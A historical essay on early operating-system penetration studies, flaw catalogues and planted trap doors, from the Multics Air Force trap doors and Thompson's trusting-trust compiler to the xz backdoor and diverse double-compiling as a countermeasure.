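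SDC's study of OS/VS2 is more telling because IBM had by then made security a selling point. In 1973 IBM issued a statement of system integrity for OS/VS2, later known as MVS, and it has since renewed the commitment for later systems. IBM's *z/OS System Integrity* describes the commitment as covering development practices "intended to prevent" unauthorised programs from bypassing security. McPhee's *Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2* (1974) explained the general kinds of integrity problem and how Release 2 dealt with them.

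According to Weissman, people expected flaws in Release 3 to be hard to find. SDC's analysts reported that they found more than twenty "exposures" in less than ten man-hours, and that each analyst then confirmed about one flaw an hour. The figures do not show how many of these flaws gave full control of the machine. The result contradicts the expectation people had formed from IBM's account of the design, but not IBM's statement itself, which promised careful development rather than perfection.

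### VM/370 and the argument from layers

IBM's VM/370 looked more promising. It was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine could run its own operating system, called a guest.

Donovan and Madnick (1975), in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*, argued from this structure that VM/370 could provide better security than a conventional system. A conventional system has two levels, the operating system and the users' programs, and a single logical error in the operating system can defeat all its protection. VM/370 has three levels: the monitor, the guest operating systems, and the programs inside them. Someone who breaks a guest operating system still has to break the monitor to reach another virtual machine.

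Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder has a one in two chance of breaking the guest within a month and a one in five chance of breaking the monitor. If the two are independent, he has a one in ten chance of doing both. But they may not be, since the same kind of mistake can occur in both programs. And an intruder who has his own virtual machine can run whatever he likes in it, so he only has to break the monitor.

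In that case the security of VM/370 depends on the monitor being easier to get right than a full operating system. Van Buer, an SDC employee, pointed out in *VM/370 Security* that the monitor does little except divide the machine's resources among the guests, which makes it much easier to secure than MVS.

SDC and IBM tested VM/370 together in 1972 and 1973. Schaefer, a mathematician who worked at SDC, describes VM/370's monitor in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* as small, well structured for its time, and built on a simple model. When a guest tried to execute a privileged instruction, the hardware stopped it so that the monitor could check the request. The joint team nevertheless found "subtle technical flaws" in the design and implementation, and gained full control of the system "in relatively short order". Schaefer doesn't give the size of the team or the hours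 it spent.

The public account came in 1976, when Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips published *Penetrating an Operating System* in IBM's journal. They traced most of the weaknesses to input and output, and found that the relative simplicity of the design gave the greatest protection. Input and output were hard to secure because the IBM 370 used separate processors, called channels, to move data between memory and devices. A user could supply a program for a channel to run, and that program could change itself while running. Weissman reports failed attempts to make this safe by analysing the channel programs beforehand. The Multics argument checker had a similar weakness, since it approved pointers that could change before ring 0 used them.

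The result does not refute Donovan and Madnick, who had made a comparative claim and acknowledged that no major software system had withstood determined efforts to penetrate it. Testing the comparison would require equally capable teams to spend the same time attacking VM/370 and a conventional system, and nobody seems to have done this. The limited evidence available favors their claim, since SDC's team had to look for subtle flaws in VM/370 but was confirming one flaw an hour in OS/VS2.

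But a customer deciding whether to put secrets on VM/370 needed to know whether it was secure enough, and he could not learn that from a comparison with worse systems. The team had finished its final report in October 1973, well before Donovan and Madnick published. Weissman lists that report among those that were proprietary or classified. He and an IBM researcher, Laszlo Belady, had presented some of the work at a workshop in France in 1974, but it is not clear whether Donovan and Madnick knew of the work.

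### Twelve students and the Michigan Terminal System

*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, 1980) is the fullest public account of a penetration study after the Multics report. It describes an attack on the Michigan Terminal System (MTS) by twelve students in a graduate class at the University of Michigan. MTS ran on IBM and compatible machines and served about 25,000 accounts, with more than 250 people at terminals on a typical afternoon.

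The university's Computing Center invited the test. Its staff gave the students all the documentation, the full program listings and lectures on the system's internals, because they had designed the current version to resist even users who had read all of this material. The students were to attack as ordinary authorised users, without physical entry, tricks on the operators or misuse of administrative procedures. They aimed to read or change other people's files and, secondarily, to crash the system.

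All twelve students had used MTS for years and had taken a course in operating system design, but none had formal experience with penetration testing. They adopted SDC's method and divided the system's components among three groups, with one student as project manager. They had one semester, and there was some doubt at first that they would find anything the regular staff had missed.

The security of MTS depended on one area of memory, the system segment, which held each user's identity, accounting data and privileges, as well as the settings of the protection mechanism. MTS blocked access to the segment while a user's own code was running and restored it when a system routine ran on the user's behalf. Anyone who could trick a system routine into changing the segment could take on another user's identity, or switch off the protection and take over the machine. The students called this a total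 penetration. Early in the project they found a flaw that allowed it, but they did not at first realise how much control it gave them.

Hebbard and colleagues achieved several total penetrations. In some, a system routine checked user-supplied addresses, but the addresses could change before the routine used them. In others, MTS stored its working data where a user could alter it, so the user could make it write to the wrong place or run the user's code with system privileges. They classed some of these flaws as "design oversights", so not all of them can count as mistakes in implementing a good design.

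The file system withstood every direct attack, and the students found no significant flaws in the command processor or the other high-level parts. But these parts protected nobody after a total penetration, because an intruder who had taken on another user's identity could open that user's files. The students gave the input and output code little attention because users could not reach it directly without first defeating the main protection. This was a sensible way to save time, but it means their study is no evidence that the code was sound.

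They also found passwords in an area of memory that every user could read, several ways to get free computer time, and a rare sequence of instructions that effectively crashed the system. Word of one flaw leaked out during the project, and the team became more careful. By the time the paper appeared, MTS no longer had any of the known flaws.

### The Burroughs study

A. L. Wilkinson and colleagues published a similar university study of a Burroughs machine in January 1981. Burroughs computers attached tags to data in memory, and these tags determined such things as whether a program could write there. Compilers were allowed to set the tags, but ordinary users' programs were not. The system's safety therefore depended on running only programs that a trusted compiler had produced.

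Weissman, summarising the study, notes that code imported from elsewhere could bypass the checks. According to *Failure to Detect Change to File Type* (1999), an entry in the DOVES vulnerability database, the flaw affected all versions of the Burroughs B6700 and let an attacker read or alter any location in memory. The system accepted program files from magnetic tape without detecting that someone had changed their type, and the recommended remedy was to stop loading such files from tape. That remedy leaves the tags unchanged, which suggests that they worked as intended on programs that had come through the compiler. The protection failed because it relied on the assumption that all programs had come through the compiler.

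### Did tiger teams always succeed?

Walker wrote in 1980 that tiger teams had a "record of success in penetrating all commercial systems attempted". *Computer Operating System Vulnerabilities*, an article written for NSA staff in March 1979, said that a knowledgeable user could penetrate any computer system. *The Security of Managers' Information* (1979), from the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, gave a secondhand report that "just about every" carefully planned attempt succeeded. The National Bureau of Standards was more cautious in 1976. It thought an experienced programmer could break the security of most systems of the time if he had spent much time on the system and understood its inner workings in great detail.

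These statements are less independent than they look. Walker cites only Linde's 1975 paper. The NSA article lists both that paper and the Bureau's report as references, and the newsletter repeated what others had said. SDC and the Air Force did much of the underlying work, and their researchers met in the same working groups. Some accounts may also describe the same test. Schaefer credits the Air Force team with breaking into DIAOLS, a Defense Intelligence Agency system, which may be the intelligence system that Schell did not name.

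Schaefer also shows that some attempts failed. Vendors invited tiger teams to attack their products and advertised the result when a team found nothing. He adds that a new team could then generally get into the same system within a couple of weeks. Walker's statement could still be true, because it is about systems rather than attempts, but Schaefer's "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The available evidence supports the safer claim that nearly every commercial system that capable people kept attacking was penetrated, usually soon.

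The researchers had their own reasons to want successful break-ins. Computer security was short of money in the 1970s, and Schaefer writes that researchers set out "to create legitimate demand" for their work, with tiger teams as a form of "consciousness-raising". Only a successful break-in supported a request for funds. When a team failed to break into a commercial product, the vendor could at least publicize the result in its advertising, but a failed attempt inside an intelligence agency had no such outlet. The Michigan students probably would not have had a paper to publish if they had found nothing in their semester.

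The choice of targets probably had the opposite effect. Schell's team tested machines proposed as secure enough for sensitive data, so the machines should have been more secure than average. But nearly all the known targets were general-purpose systems whose users could write programs, which Anderson's panel had already identified as the hardest to defend. The record shows little about machines that only answered fixed queries.

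Secrecy kept both successes and failures out of the published record. The reports that Weissman describes as proprietary or classified include studies of VM/370, a Fujitsu system and Univac's EXEC-8. Vendors feared that a leak could ruin a product, and the National Bureau of Standards limited the detail it published to avoid helping attackers.

Counting Multics, the studies described here record successful penetrations of seven systems: Multics, GCOS, the TSO machine, OS/VS2, VM/370, MTS and the Burroughs B6700. Even if seven other systems had withstood equally serious attacks that nobody reported, half of all the systems tested would have failed, and that rate would still have been too high to trust an untested system with secrets.

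### What a test can prove

Karger and Schell agreed with Anderson and Walker that failing to penetrate a system does not show that it is secure. Weissman agreed too, although he had made his career in penetration testing. Hebbard and colleagues also accepted that no study could be sure of finding all the flaws, or even a given fraction of them.

Hebbard and colleagues differed from Karger and Schell over what to do until better designs arrived. Nobody could yet buy a system built around a security kernel, and universities still needed operating systems. Hebbard and colleagues described penetration testing as a cost-effective way to improve existing systems in the meantime. They thought it also measured the "work factor", the effort an attacker needs, which matters because an attack is not worth making if it takes more effort than the gain justifies.

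A successful test sets only an upper limit on the effort needed to break into a system. If twelve students can take over MTS in a semester, so can anyone else with the same skills, time and access, and someone cleverer or luckier might do it in a week. Early in the 1980s, a sensitive agency gave one team a week to reach a dummy file on a system the agency considered well protected. Weissman reports that the team had effective control of the operating system after an hour, and the agency stopped the test.

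Hebbard and colleagues argued that MTS compared well with similar systems because they had found "only a few critical flaws" after an intensive effort, and that it gave its users "excellent security". The comparison is weak because other teams had different skills, time and access. The same paper reports that the students found flaws "at an increasing rate until time had run out". If they had been running short of flaws to find, the rate should have been falling.

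Weissman's typical figures illustrate the same difficulty. A team of four writes down 1,000 suspected flaws and leaves about 600 unchecked. These are the less promising ones, but if one in twenty were real, the system would still contain 30 flaws that the team had already thought of.

Repairing the flaws that a team finds is worthwhile because, as Hebbard and colleagues pointed out, they are the ones another attacker is most likely to notice. But repairs do not make the system safe, as Anderson's panel had found, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the vendor has not fixed. Schaefer recalls that after repairs, a new team often found flaws of a completely different kind, and that tiger teams learned to attack the repairs first. Hebbard and colleagues wrote of the "long-range futility" of patching holes, and suggested spending the money on detecting break-ins and recovering from them.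 However, an intruder with full control may alter the records that would reveal him, as Schell says his team did on Multics.

The course slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) say that a penetration study's value lies in its documentation and conclusions, including whether the flaws are endemic, and not in whether the team got in. The Michigan students similarly thought the most important part of their own work was finding out which controls depended on which others. Repairing a flawed routine closed one way into the system segment, but the Computing Center also found it useful to know that everything else in MTS depended on that segment.

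## Catalogues of security flaws and where the flaws arose

A tiger team needs only one exploitable flaw to take over a machine, so a successful attack is poor evidence of how flaws usually get into a system. In the 1970s several groups began to catalogue large numbers of flaws. Readers can ask of each catalogued flaw whether a design review could have caught it.

### Seven classes of flaw

RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems) was an ARPA-funded project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. Its final report, *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin et al., 1976), sorted flaws into seven classes. Its examples came from IBM's OS/MVT (a version of OS/360), the UNIVAC 1100 Series system, and TENEX, which the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote for the PDP-10 computer. The last column below counts the specific flaws in these three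 systems that the report lists under each class.

| Class | What goes wrong | Flaws described |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete parameter validation | The system does not fully check the values that a user's program passes to it | 0 |
| Inconsistent parameter validation | Several routines check the same value by different rules | 0 |
| Implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data | Sensitive data are left where a user can read, infer or change them | 4 |
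| Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | A value can change between the check and the use | 1 |
| Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication | The system does not establish who is asking, what he is asking for, or whether he may have it | 7 |
| Violable prohibition or limit | The manual states a limit that the system does not enforce | 1 |
| Exploitable logic error | A user can deliberately trigger an ordinary bug | 4 |

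Another flaw was in hardware. Some of the telephone equipment used with TENEX could not signal that a caller had hung up, so the next caller could end up in the previous caller's session.

Flaws in checking parameters weren't necessarily rare, despite the zeros. The researchers illustrated both kinds with general examples but left out known flaws that were still easy to exploit, and some of those may have belonged to these two kinds.

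The seven classes describe kinds of mistake rather than the stage at which they occurred, but the examples often make the stage clear. IBM designed OS/MVT to protect itself against users' accidents and made no explicit attempt to stop deliberate tampering. A design review that read the stated aims of a system like this would have been enough to reject it for secret work. A committee of IBM's own customers had complained as early as 1964 that very little was being done about data security.

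A design review would have been less useful for TENEX, whose designers had considered security. Over more than two years, the project found 20 to 30 flaws in TENEX and analysed 13 or 14 in depth. One was in a rarely used system call for deleting files. The usual call checked that the user had permission, but the programmer of the other left the check out, so users could delete almost any file. The UNIVAC system had a similar flaw. It gave a user access to a block of memory before checking that the user had a right to it, and the repair was to swap two groups of instructions. A reviewer would have approved both designs because they included the necessary check.

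Another TENEX flaw would have been hard to find even in the code. The password checker compared a guess with the real password one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake. A separate feature let users find out when the system had touched a page of their memory. By combining the two, a user could learn how much of a guess was right. For a password of *N* characters, each with 64 possible values, this cut the number of guesses from the order of 64<sup>*N*</sup> to the order of 64 × *N*, or from about 69 billion to 384 for six characters. Abbott and colleagues pointed out that someone could have proved both the password checker and the memory mapping correct without discovering the leak.

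They concluded that there were only five to fifteen basic flaws, depending on how they are described, and that these recurred because machines and operating systems resembled each other. If that is right, a reviewer with a good checklist should do much better than one without. But a checklist helps only with the material the reviewer examines, and reviewing the design of TENEX would not have revealed its missing check.

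### The Protection Analysis collection

ARPA also paid for the Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Anderson had complained that the result of a penetration test depends on who is on the team. In *Protection Analysis* (1978), Bisbey and Hollingworth wanted to break the search for flaws into methodical steps, some of them automated, that would depend as little as possible on the searchers' skill and motivation.

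Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, describe what became of the project. Its researchers recorded more than 100 errors that could allow a penetration, from GCOS, Multics, Unix and the three systems that RISOS had studied. They started with ten categories and reduced them to four:

- domain errors, where the boundaries between protected areas leak;
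- validation errors, where a program fails to check what it receives;
- naming errors, as when a user keeps access to something the system has since deleted;
- serialization errors, where something changes partway through an operation that should have been indivisible.

The researchers thought their method worked very well, but they could not automate it, and interest moved to building systems without such errors. They never published their collection of flaws, and it no longer exists. It was twice the size of any set that can still be sorted by origin.

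### MIT's list of Multics holes

MIT kept a running list of the security holes in Multics. Saltzer and Hunt (1974), in *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6*, included every reported hole that they had verified but MIT had not yet repaired in its standard system by 25 February 1974. Each copy carried its recipient's name, because MIT wanted to repair the holes on a schedule rather than in a rush.

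The list has 24 entries, of which 22 describe specific holes. The other two cover the facility for resetting file dates and, in general terms, what users can learn by watching each other's activity. Nine of the 22 holes could only be used to deny service to other users, for instance by crashing the system or filling a queue. The other 13 could expose information, and nine of those could also let someone change it.

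In the covering letter, Saltzer wrote that none of the holes found so far was a fundamental design error and that all were "relatively simple implementation goofs or localized design slip-ups". He was not a neutral judge, because he had helped to design the system, and "localized design slip-ups" is a broad category. Anyone with permission to send a user mail could also read and delete the mail already in that user's mailbox. An entry point for reading performance figures could read any data in ring 0, including passwords as people typed them. The operator of the accounting system needed access to every directory, because Multics stored its records of disk use there. A reviewer could have objected to any of these after reading an accurate description of the feature.

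Other holes would not have appeared in a description of the system. A routine for passing messages between programs used a number supplied by the sender without checking that it was in range. On a busy system, a user dialling in might find his terminal attached to someone else's session, apparently because two parts of the system sometimes acted in the wrong order, though Saltzer and Hunt thought the design of the interface was sound. High-speed telephone lines had the same fault as those on TENEX, since the equipment could not detect that a caller had hung up.

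One hole was in the compiled code. The 6180 processor checked users' pointers by tracking which ring each one had come from, but early versions of the compiler produced instructions that copied pointers without this protection. Later versions were correct, but over 20 per cent of the procedures in ring 0 still used code compiled by the first version. Reviewers could therefore have approved the hardware design, the source code and the current compiler without finding the hole.

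Some repairs protected only against accidents. Users could crash an early version of the system by flooding a table of messages. The programmers added limits that stopped the common cases, but Saltzer and Hunt warned that a determined attacker could still exploit the underlying weakness. A repair to another module introduced a new flaw that let a malicious user lock other people out of their files.

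It can be hard to tell a design flaw from a coding flaw. Multics accepted decks of punched cards without verifying who had submitted them, and it let the submitter choose the directory where their contents would appear. An intruder could use this to plant a program where another user would run it. Saltzer and Hunt proposed that the system instead send the user a message saying where to find the file. Landwehr and colleagues describe what seems to be the same flaw and report that, according to one of the designers, the original design had called for a protected directory and a message. The programmer may have found this too complicated and left it out, which would make it a coding flaw, although it looks like a design flaw in Saltzer and Hunt's list.

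### Failures outside the operating system

The next year, Saltzer (1975) collected 17 real failures for an MIT course in *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, disguising some of them to avoid embarrassing anyone. Several began in places where a reviewer of an operating system's protection would have had no reason to look.

Two of them concerned CTSS, the time-sharing system that MIT used before Multics. Its administrator printed the list of users whenever he changed it. The printout included their passwords, which he did not need, and a student found an old copy in a wastebasket. Another time, the administrator was editing the list while a colleague edited the message users saw at login. The text editor gave its temporary copy the same name in both sessions, so the complete list of passwords ended up in the login message.

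A Defense Department time-sharing system was supposed to be secure enough for classified work. A friendly penetration team altered a copy of the operating system and mailed it to the site with an imitation of the manufacturer's usual letter, and the staff installed it. No review of the genuine system could have revealed the alterations.

In another case, the managers of a large operating system project gave each part of the system a quota of protected memory to keep the system small. The quotas were often too small, so programmers had to put system data where users could alter them. Saltzer says later repairs never brought the system's protection to an acceptable level. To predict this result, a reviewer would have needed to know about the quota, which was a project management decision.

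### Fifty flaws by origin

The most useful catalogue for this question came much later, when Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory collected 50 flaws that others had published. They recorded how and when each flaw entered the system and where in the system it was.

They counted 32 flaws as accidental, ten as malicious, and eight as deliberate but not malicious, such as a feature that does its intended job but also gives an attacker a way in. Of the 50 flaws, 35 were in operating systems, 11 in supporting software such as compilers and utilities, three in hardware, and one in an application. Validation errors were the largest accidental group, with ten, although RISOS had listed no specific flaws from its three systems under its two parameter-checking classes.

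They recorded whether each flaw arose during development, maintenance or operation. Development ends with the first release, maintenance covers controlled changes after that, and operation includes unauthorised changes to a system in use. This table groups their cases by system.

| System | Specification and design | Source code | Object code | Maintenance | Operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
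| IBM mainframes | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Multics | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Michigan Terminal System | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Unix | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Others | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| **All** | **22** | **15** | **1** | **3** | **9** | **50** |

At face value, a perfect design review could have caught 22 of the 50 flaws. The other 28 arose in source code, object code (the machine code a compiler produces), maintenance or operation. One of the three maintenance flaws appeared in a new release of a Digital Equipment Corporation operating system, after an earlier release had passed a government security evaluation.

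The 44 per cent share for design depends on how one counts eight of the 50 flaws. All nine flaws in the operation column are malicious programs, and eight of those are viruses and Trojan horses on personal computers. Leaving out those eight raises the share for design to 22 of 42, just over half. One could also blame them on design, since Landwehr and colleagues say that the designers of personal computer systems had paid little attention to security. The share would then be 30 of 50.

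They also had to guess at some origins. They blamed the specification where the code clearly followed it, and the code where they could not confirm that. Three of the eight IBM design flaws are marked with a question mark. The TENEX password leak is listed under source code, although by the RISOS account each of the two parts involved could have been proved correct. This taxonomy is loose by the standard of Bishop and Bailey's *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), which defines a taxonomy as a system that lets one identify each thing uniquely.

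The bigger problem is that the sample was not random. Landwehr and colleagues say so repeatedly and warn readers against drawing strong conclusions from the counts. They used old flaws with clear public descriptions and tried to include a wide variety, which probably gives rare kinds too much weight. A system may be missing from the catalogue only because nobody had tested it thoroughly or published the results.

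With that caution, the rows for Multics and IBM can be compared. Every IBM flaw except a logic bomb left by a disgruntled employee is in the design column, but only two of the nine Multics flaws are. This is roughly what one would expect if Multics was designed well, because careful design removes design flaws and leaves mostly flaws that a design review would not find. If so, a design review misses the largest share of flaws in the systems that deserve to pass it. Nine cases each are far too few to establish this, but the Air Force's findings on the Honeywell 645 are consistent with it. Landwehr and colleagues put one of those four flaws under design, one under source code and two under maintenance.

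The 22 design flaws are also evidence against relying on reviews, because nearly all of them reached released products. Landwehr and colleagues say that specifications normally get extensive review, though they do not record whether anyone reviewed these ones for security. The catalogue leaves out flaws that reviewers caught before release, so nobody can use it to work out how often reviews succeed. It does establish that flaws get past reviewers even in the documents they are supposed to read.

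Design flaws were not always repaired once found. One early operating system ran code from a user's own memory with full system privileges when handling input and output. By the time anyone recognised this as a security flaw, removing it would have made the system incompatible with too much other software, so the flaw remained.

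## Planted trap doors and the trusting-trust attack

Most of the flaws in these catalogues were mistakes, and an attacker who relies on one loses access when the maintenance staff repair it. Karger and Schell expected a professional attacker to use a flaw only long enough to plant a trap door, a hidden change to the system that gives access to anyone who knows the trigger. The trap door can keep working after the flaw is repaired.

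An attacker does not need to find a flaw if he can tamper with the software before the customer receives it. Karger and Schell pointed out that a spy could take a job with the manufacturer, break into its programmers' computer, or intercept an update in the mail. He could also write his own update and send it with forged stationery, as the friendly team in Saltzer's case studies did to a Defense Department site. At the time of the Multics study, Honeywell was developing the software for a military command system on a fairly open time-sharing machine in Phoenix, using programmers who had no security clearance.

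### The two Multics trap doors

The Air Force team wanted to know whether a trap door would get past quality checks and whether Honeywell would then ship it to customers. The team used the access it had gained at MIT, where the developers kept the libraries they used to build new releases. It altered the compiled binary code but not the source code, so the change didn't appear in program listings. Finding such a change requires comparing the binary with the compiler's listing bit by bit, but recompiling the altered routine removes it.

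The team almost lost its first trap door that way. It learned that the developers were about to revise and recompile the routine it had altered, so it put the trap door in a different routine just before the new release. Any program that called this routine with the right 72-bit key could read or change any word in ring 0. The routine worked normally for every other caller.

This trap door did not reach other sites. According to the 1974 report, the Air Force briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, and the company then recompiled the routine to keep the trap door from spreading. In 2002 Karger and Schell wrote instead that it did not spread because Honeywell was phasing out the 645. Both explanations may be true. In either case, the team had not yet shown that a manufacturer would ship a trap door.

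The team planted another trap door in the software for the new 6180, on the development machine at MIT. They deliberately made it harmless, so it would give nobody access unless someone changed one instruction. Karger and Schell then verified that Honeywell had delivered it to the 6180 in the basement of the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at this, mentioning a change that "could have included a trap door" and had gone to every 6180 site. Nobody found the trap door until about a year after the report came out, when it returned an unexpected error during an intensive security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer.

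Van Vleck, who runs a website on the history of Multics, writes there that "No back door was ever discovered in any 6180 Multics." This contradicts Karger and Schell if the harmless change counts as a back door. They are the better source because they planted it, and they cite another page of the same website that describes its discovery at General Motors, though they say that page wrongly credits the MITRE Corporation with planting it. Van Vleck lists their 2002 paper among his references, so he may not have counted a change that gave no access as a back door, or he may have left an old sentence uncorrected. Karger and Schell also seem to exclude such changes when they say in the same paper that they left no trap doors behind.

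Honeywell sent its customers a binary that did not match the source code, even though the change produced a visible error. Nobody could have found the change by reviewing the design of Multics or by reading the source. One shipment is not enough to show how often such a change would go undetected, and a working trap door might have attracted attention that this harmless one did not.

### A trap door in the compiler

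The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the system's source code. Van Vleck writes that this allowed the Air Force, at least in theory, to inspect every line and recompile everything. Recompiling would erase any trap door that existed only in the operating system's binary.

Karger and Schell had already described two ways around this precaution. An attacker could alter the source code as well as the binary, so that customers who recompiled would install the trap door themselves. A subtle change to a complicated routine could escape all but the closest reading. The attacker could instead alter the compiler, the program that translates source code into binary.

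Most of ring 0 was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. The developers therefore compiled each new version of the compiler with the existing one. Karger and Schell imagined a compiler with two hidden additions in its binary. The first detects when the compiler is compiling part of ring 0 and adds a trap door to the result. The second detects when it is compiling a compiler and copies both additions into the new binary.

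All the source code can now be clean. If the customer recompiles the operating system, the compiler puts the trap door back. If he suspects the compiler and recompiles that too, the old binary compiles the new one and inserts both additions into it. To get rid of them, he needs a compiler that doesn't have them, and he can't make one with the compiler he has.

Karger and Schell did not build this trap door, but they thought it "quite practical". They estimated that it would take perhaps five times as much effort as their other work, because the attacker would need to know the compiler's design in detail. They did not say which work they were comparing it to. Five times the 257 man-hours for all their tasks is 1,285, or about 32 working weeks for one person, while five times the 18 man-hours for the ordinary trap door is only 90. They also noted that an assembler, which translates a lower-level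 language, could carry the same kind of trap door. An attacker could instead alter the system's startup code, which was usually complex and poorly understood, so that it inserted other trap doors each time the machine started.

### Thompson's version

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler at Bell Labs and explained the idea in three steps in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The first step is that a program can print an exact copy of itself, along with any other material its author has added.

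The second step is that a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. In Thompson's harmless example, the C compiler must translate a special character, such as a new line, into the number that stands for it, yet its source code can define the character simply by using it. This works because a programmer once wrote the number into an earlier version, and each compiler since then has built it into the next.

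In the last step, Thompson used this to hide a trap door. His compiler recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password as well as the user's own. It also recognised the compiler's source code and put both changes into the new binary. He could then delete the malicious code from the source, and every later version of the compiler built with that binary would still contain both changes.

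Walker's table of layers lists compiler testing as the check on this step. Ordinary test programs would not have exposed Thompson's compiler, because it mistranslated only two programs. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have altered any program that handles other programs, or even the processor's microcode, and that such changes get harder to detect at lower levels.

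Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics but could not find the reference, so he listed it as "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for help. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation when a magazine reprinted the lecture.

For decades, outsiders had only the lecture's outline of the code. In March 2023, Thompson told an audience that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox, a programmer who watched the video, asked for it and published it with notes that October in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The file dates from June 1975 at the latest, within about a year of the Air Force report. It has 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, and Cox was amazed at how small it was. A PL/I compiler was probably harder to alter, but nothing in Thompson's experience suggests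 that Karger and Schell understated the difficulty.

Thompson also tried the compiler on his colleagues. Cox pieced the story together from several accounts that differ in small details. Another Bell Labs group, PWB, copied the compiler, and eventually its login program had the secret password too. A bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed. They eventually broke the code's ability to copy itself, which left them with a clean compiler. Thompson said in 2023 that they never found out what had caused the growth. According to a rumour, the altered login program, though not the compiler, reached BBN, the firm that wrote TENEX. Thompson denied it, and Cox found that the details did not fit the code.

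### Why testing misses a secret trigger

Karger and Schell warned in 1974 against relying on tiger teams. In 2002 they made a stronger claim about trap doors, that quality assurance testing and authorised hacking are "utterly useless" for finding malicious software that acts only when given a key the testers do not know.

A tester may come across an unintentional flaw by chance, but whoever plants a trap door chooses a trigger that nobody will try by chance. The first Multics trap door used a 72-bit key, which has about 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> possible values. A tester who tried a million a second would need about 150 million years to try them all, and would first have to suspect the routine that contained the trap door.

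Karger and Schell cited Easter eggs, the jokes that programmers hide in commercial products, as evidence that programmers can get hidden code past their managers. Most Easter eggs appear only when the user does something very unlikely, and managers usually haven't approved them. The programmers seldom mean any harm.

The argument also applies to systems that do not let users write programs, because restricting users gives no protection if someone has already altered the software that enforces the restrictions. Anderson's panel had thought existing machines could run such systems safely if trustworthy people wrote the software. Karger and Schell described a trap door in the code that handles terminals. It would give unlimited access to a user who typed a special string, and users who typed normally would notice nothing.

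In a footnote, Karger and Schell clarified that penetration testing is useful for finding flaws to repair. One of them worked at the time in an IBM laboratory that did such testing.

Their argument is convincing when testers can only run the system and watch what it does. It is weaker when testers can also examine the binary, where Karger and Schell themselves said a bit-by-bit comparison would reveal a change. People have also found trap doors without knowing the trigger, by noticing side effects such as an odd error at General Motors and a compiler that kept growing at Bell Labs.

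In March 2024, Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found a similar trap door in xz, a widely used compression package for Linux. He found it because the program that handles remote logins was using more processor time than usual. The trap door let an attacker run commands on other people's machines over the internet. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Cox compares it with the first Multics trap door because both responded only to a specific and very unlikely input. Cox thinks that if it had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it would have been running in sensitive places worldwide.

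These cases can't show how often side effects reveal a trap door, because a trap door without side effects would probably not be on record. A defender needs a check that works even when the attacker makes no mistakes.

### Comparing two compilers

The government's later criteria for certifying secure systems tried to address compiler trap doors by requiring developers of systems in the top class to build new versions from source code with a compiler kept under strict configuration control. This makes it harder to tamper with the compiler later, but it does not help if the compiler already had a trap door when the controls began.

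The developers of the programming language Go avoid having a compiler that must compile itself. Cox, who led the project for more than a decade, explains that anyone can build each version with an earlier one, back to one written in C. A trap door therefore can't survive only by copying itself from one Go compiler to the next. But building the C version still requires a C compiler, which could have a trap door of its own.

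Diverse double-compiling tests a suspect compiler by comparing it with another one. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a few sentences and later forgot about it. David A. Wheeler developed it in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation, and he answers common objections in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In the simplest case, the tester has the binary and source code of the suspect compiler, and a second compiler from a different origin. He then does the following:

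1. He compiles the suspect's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that the suspect binary has had no part in making.
2. He compiles the same source code again, this time with the new compiler.
3. He compiles the same source code with the suspect binary, and compares this result with the result of step 2.

If the suspect compiler has no planted trap door, it and the new compiler are two translations of the same source code. Their binaries will normally differ because different compilers made them, but they should behave the same way, so they should produce bit-for-bit identical output when they compile the same source code. If the suspect copies a trap door into its output, the new compiler will not, and the outputs will differ.

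Wheeler says the method does not require two different compilers to produce the same binary, although objectors often assume it does. The tester compares only the output of two programs built from the same source code, and the second compiler can even produce code for another kind of processor.

The method depends on several other conditions. The second compiler must be able to compile the suspect's source code. The suspect must produce the same result each time it compiles the same source code, because a date stamp or a random choice could otherwise look like an attack. The machine and the comparison program must be trustworthy. The second compiler can be malicious, as long as its malicious behavior doesn't affect the test.

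An attacker could therefore defeat the test by putting matching trap doors in both compilers. That would be hard because the defender chooses the second compiler, possibly long after the attack, and can write a new one. A compiler written for the test can be slow and lack many features, since it only has to compile one program correctly.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works if its assumptions hold. He also tried it on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. A pass shows that the binary matches its source code, but the source code may still be malicious. In 2016, for example, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code that reported usage data to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says his method would not typically detect something like this. Someone still has to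 read the source code after a successful test, but no longer has to worry that the binary does something else.

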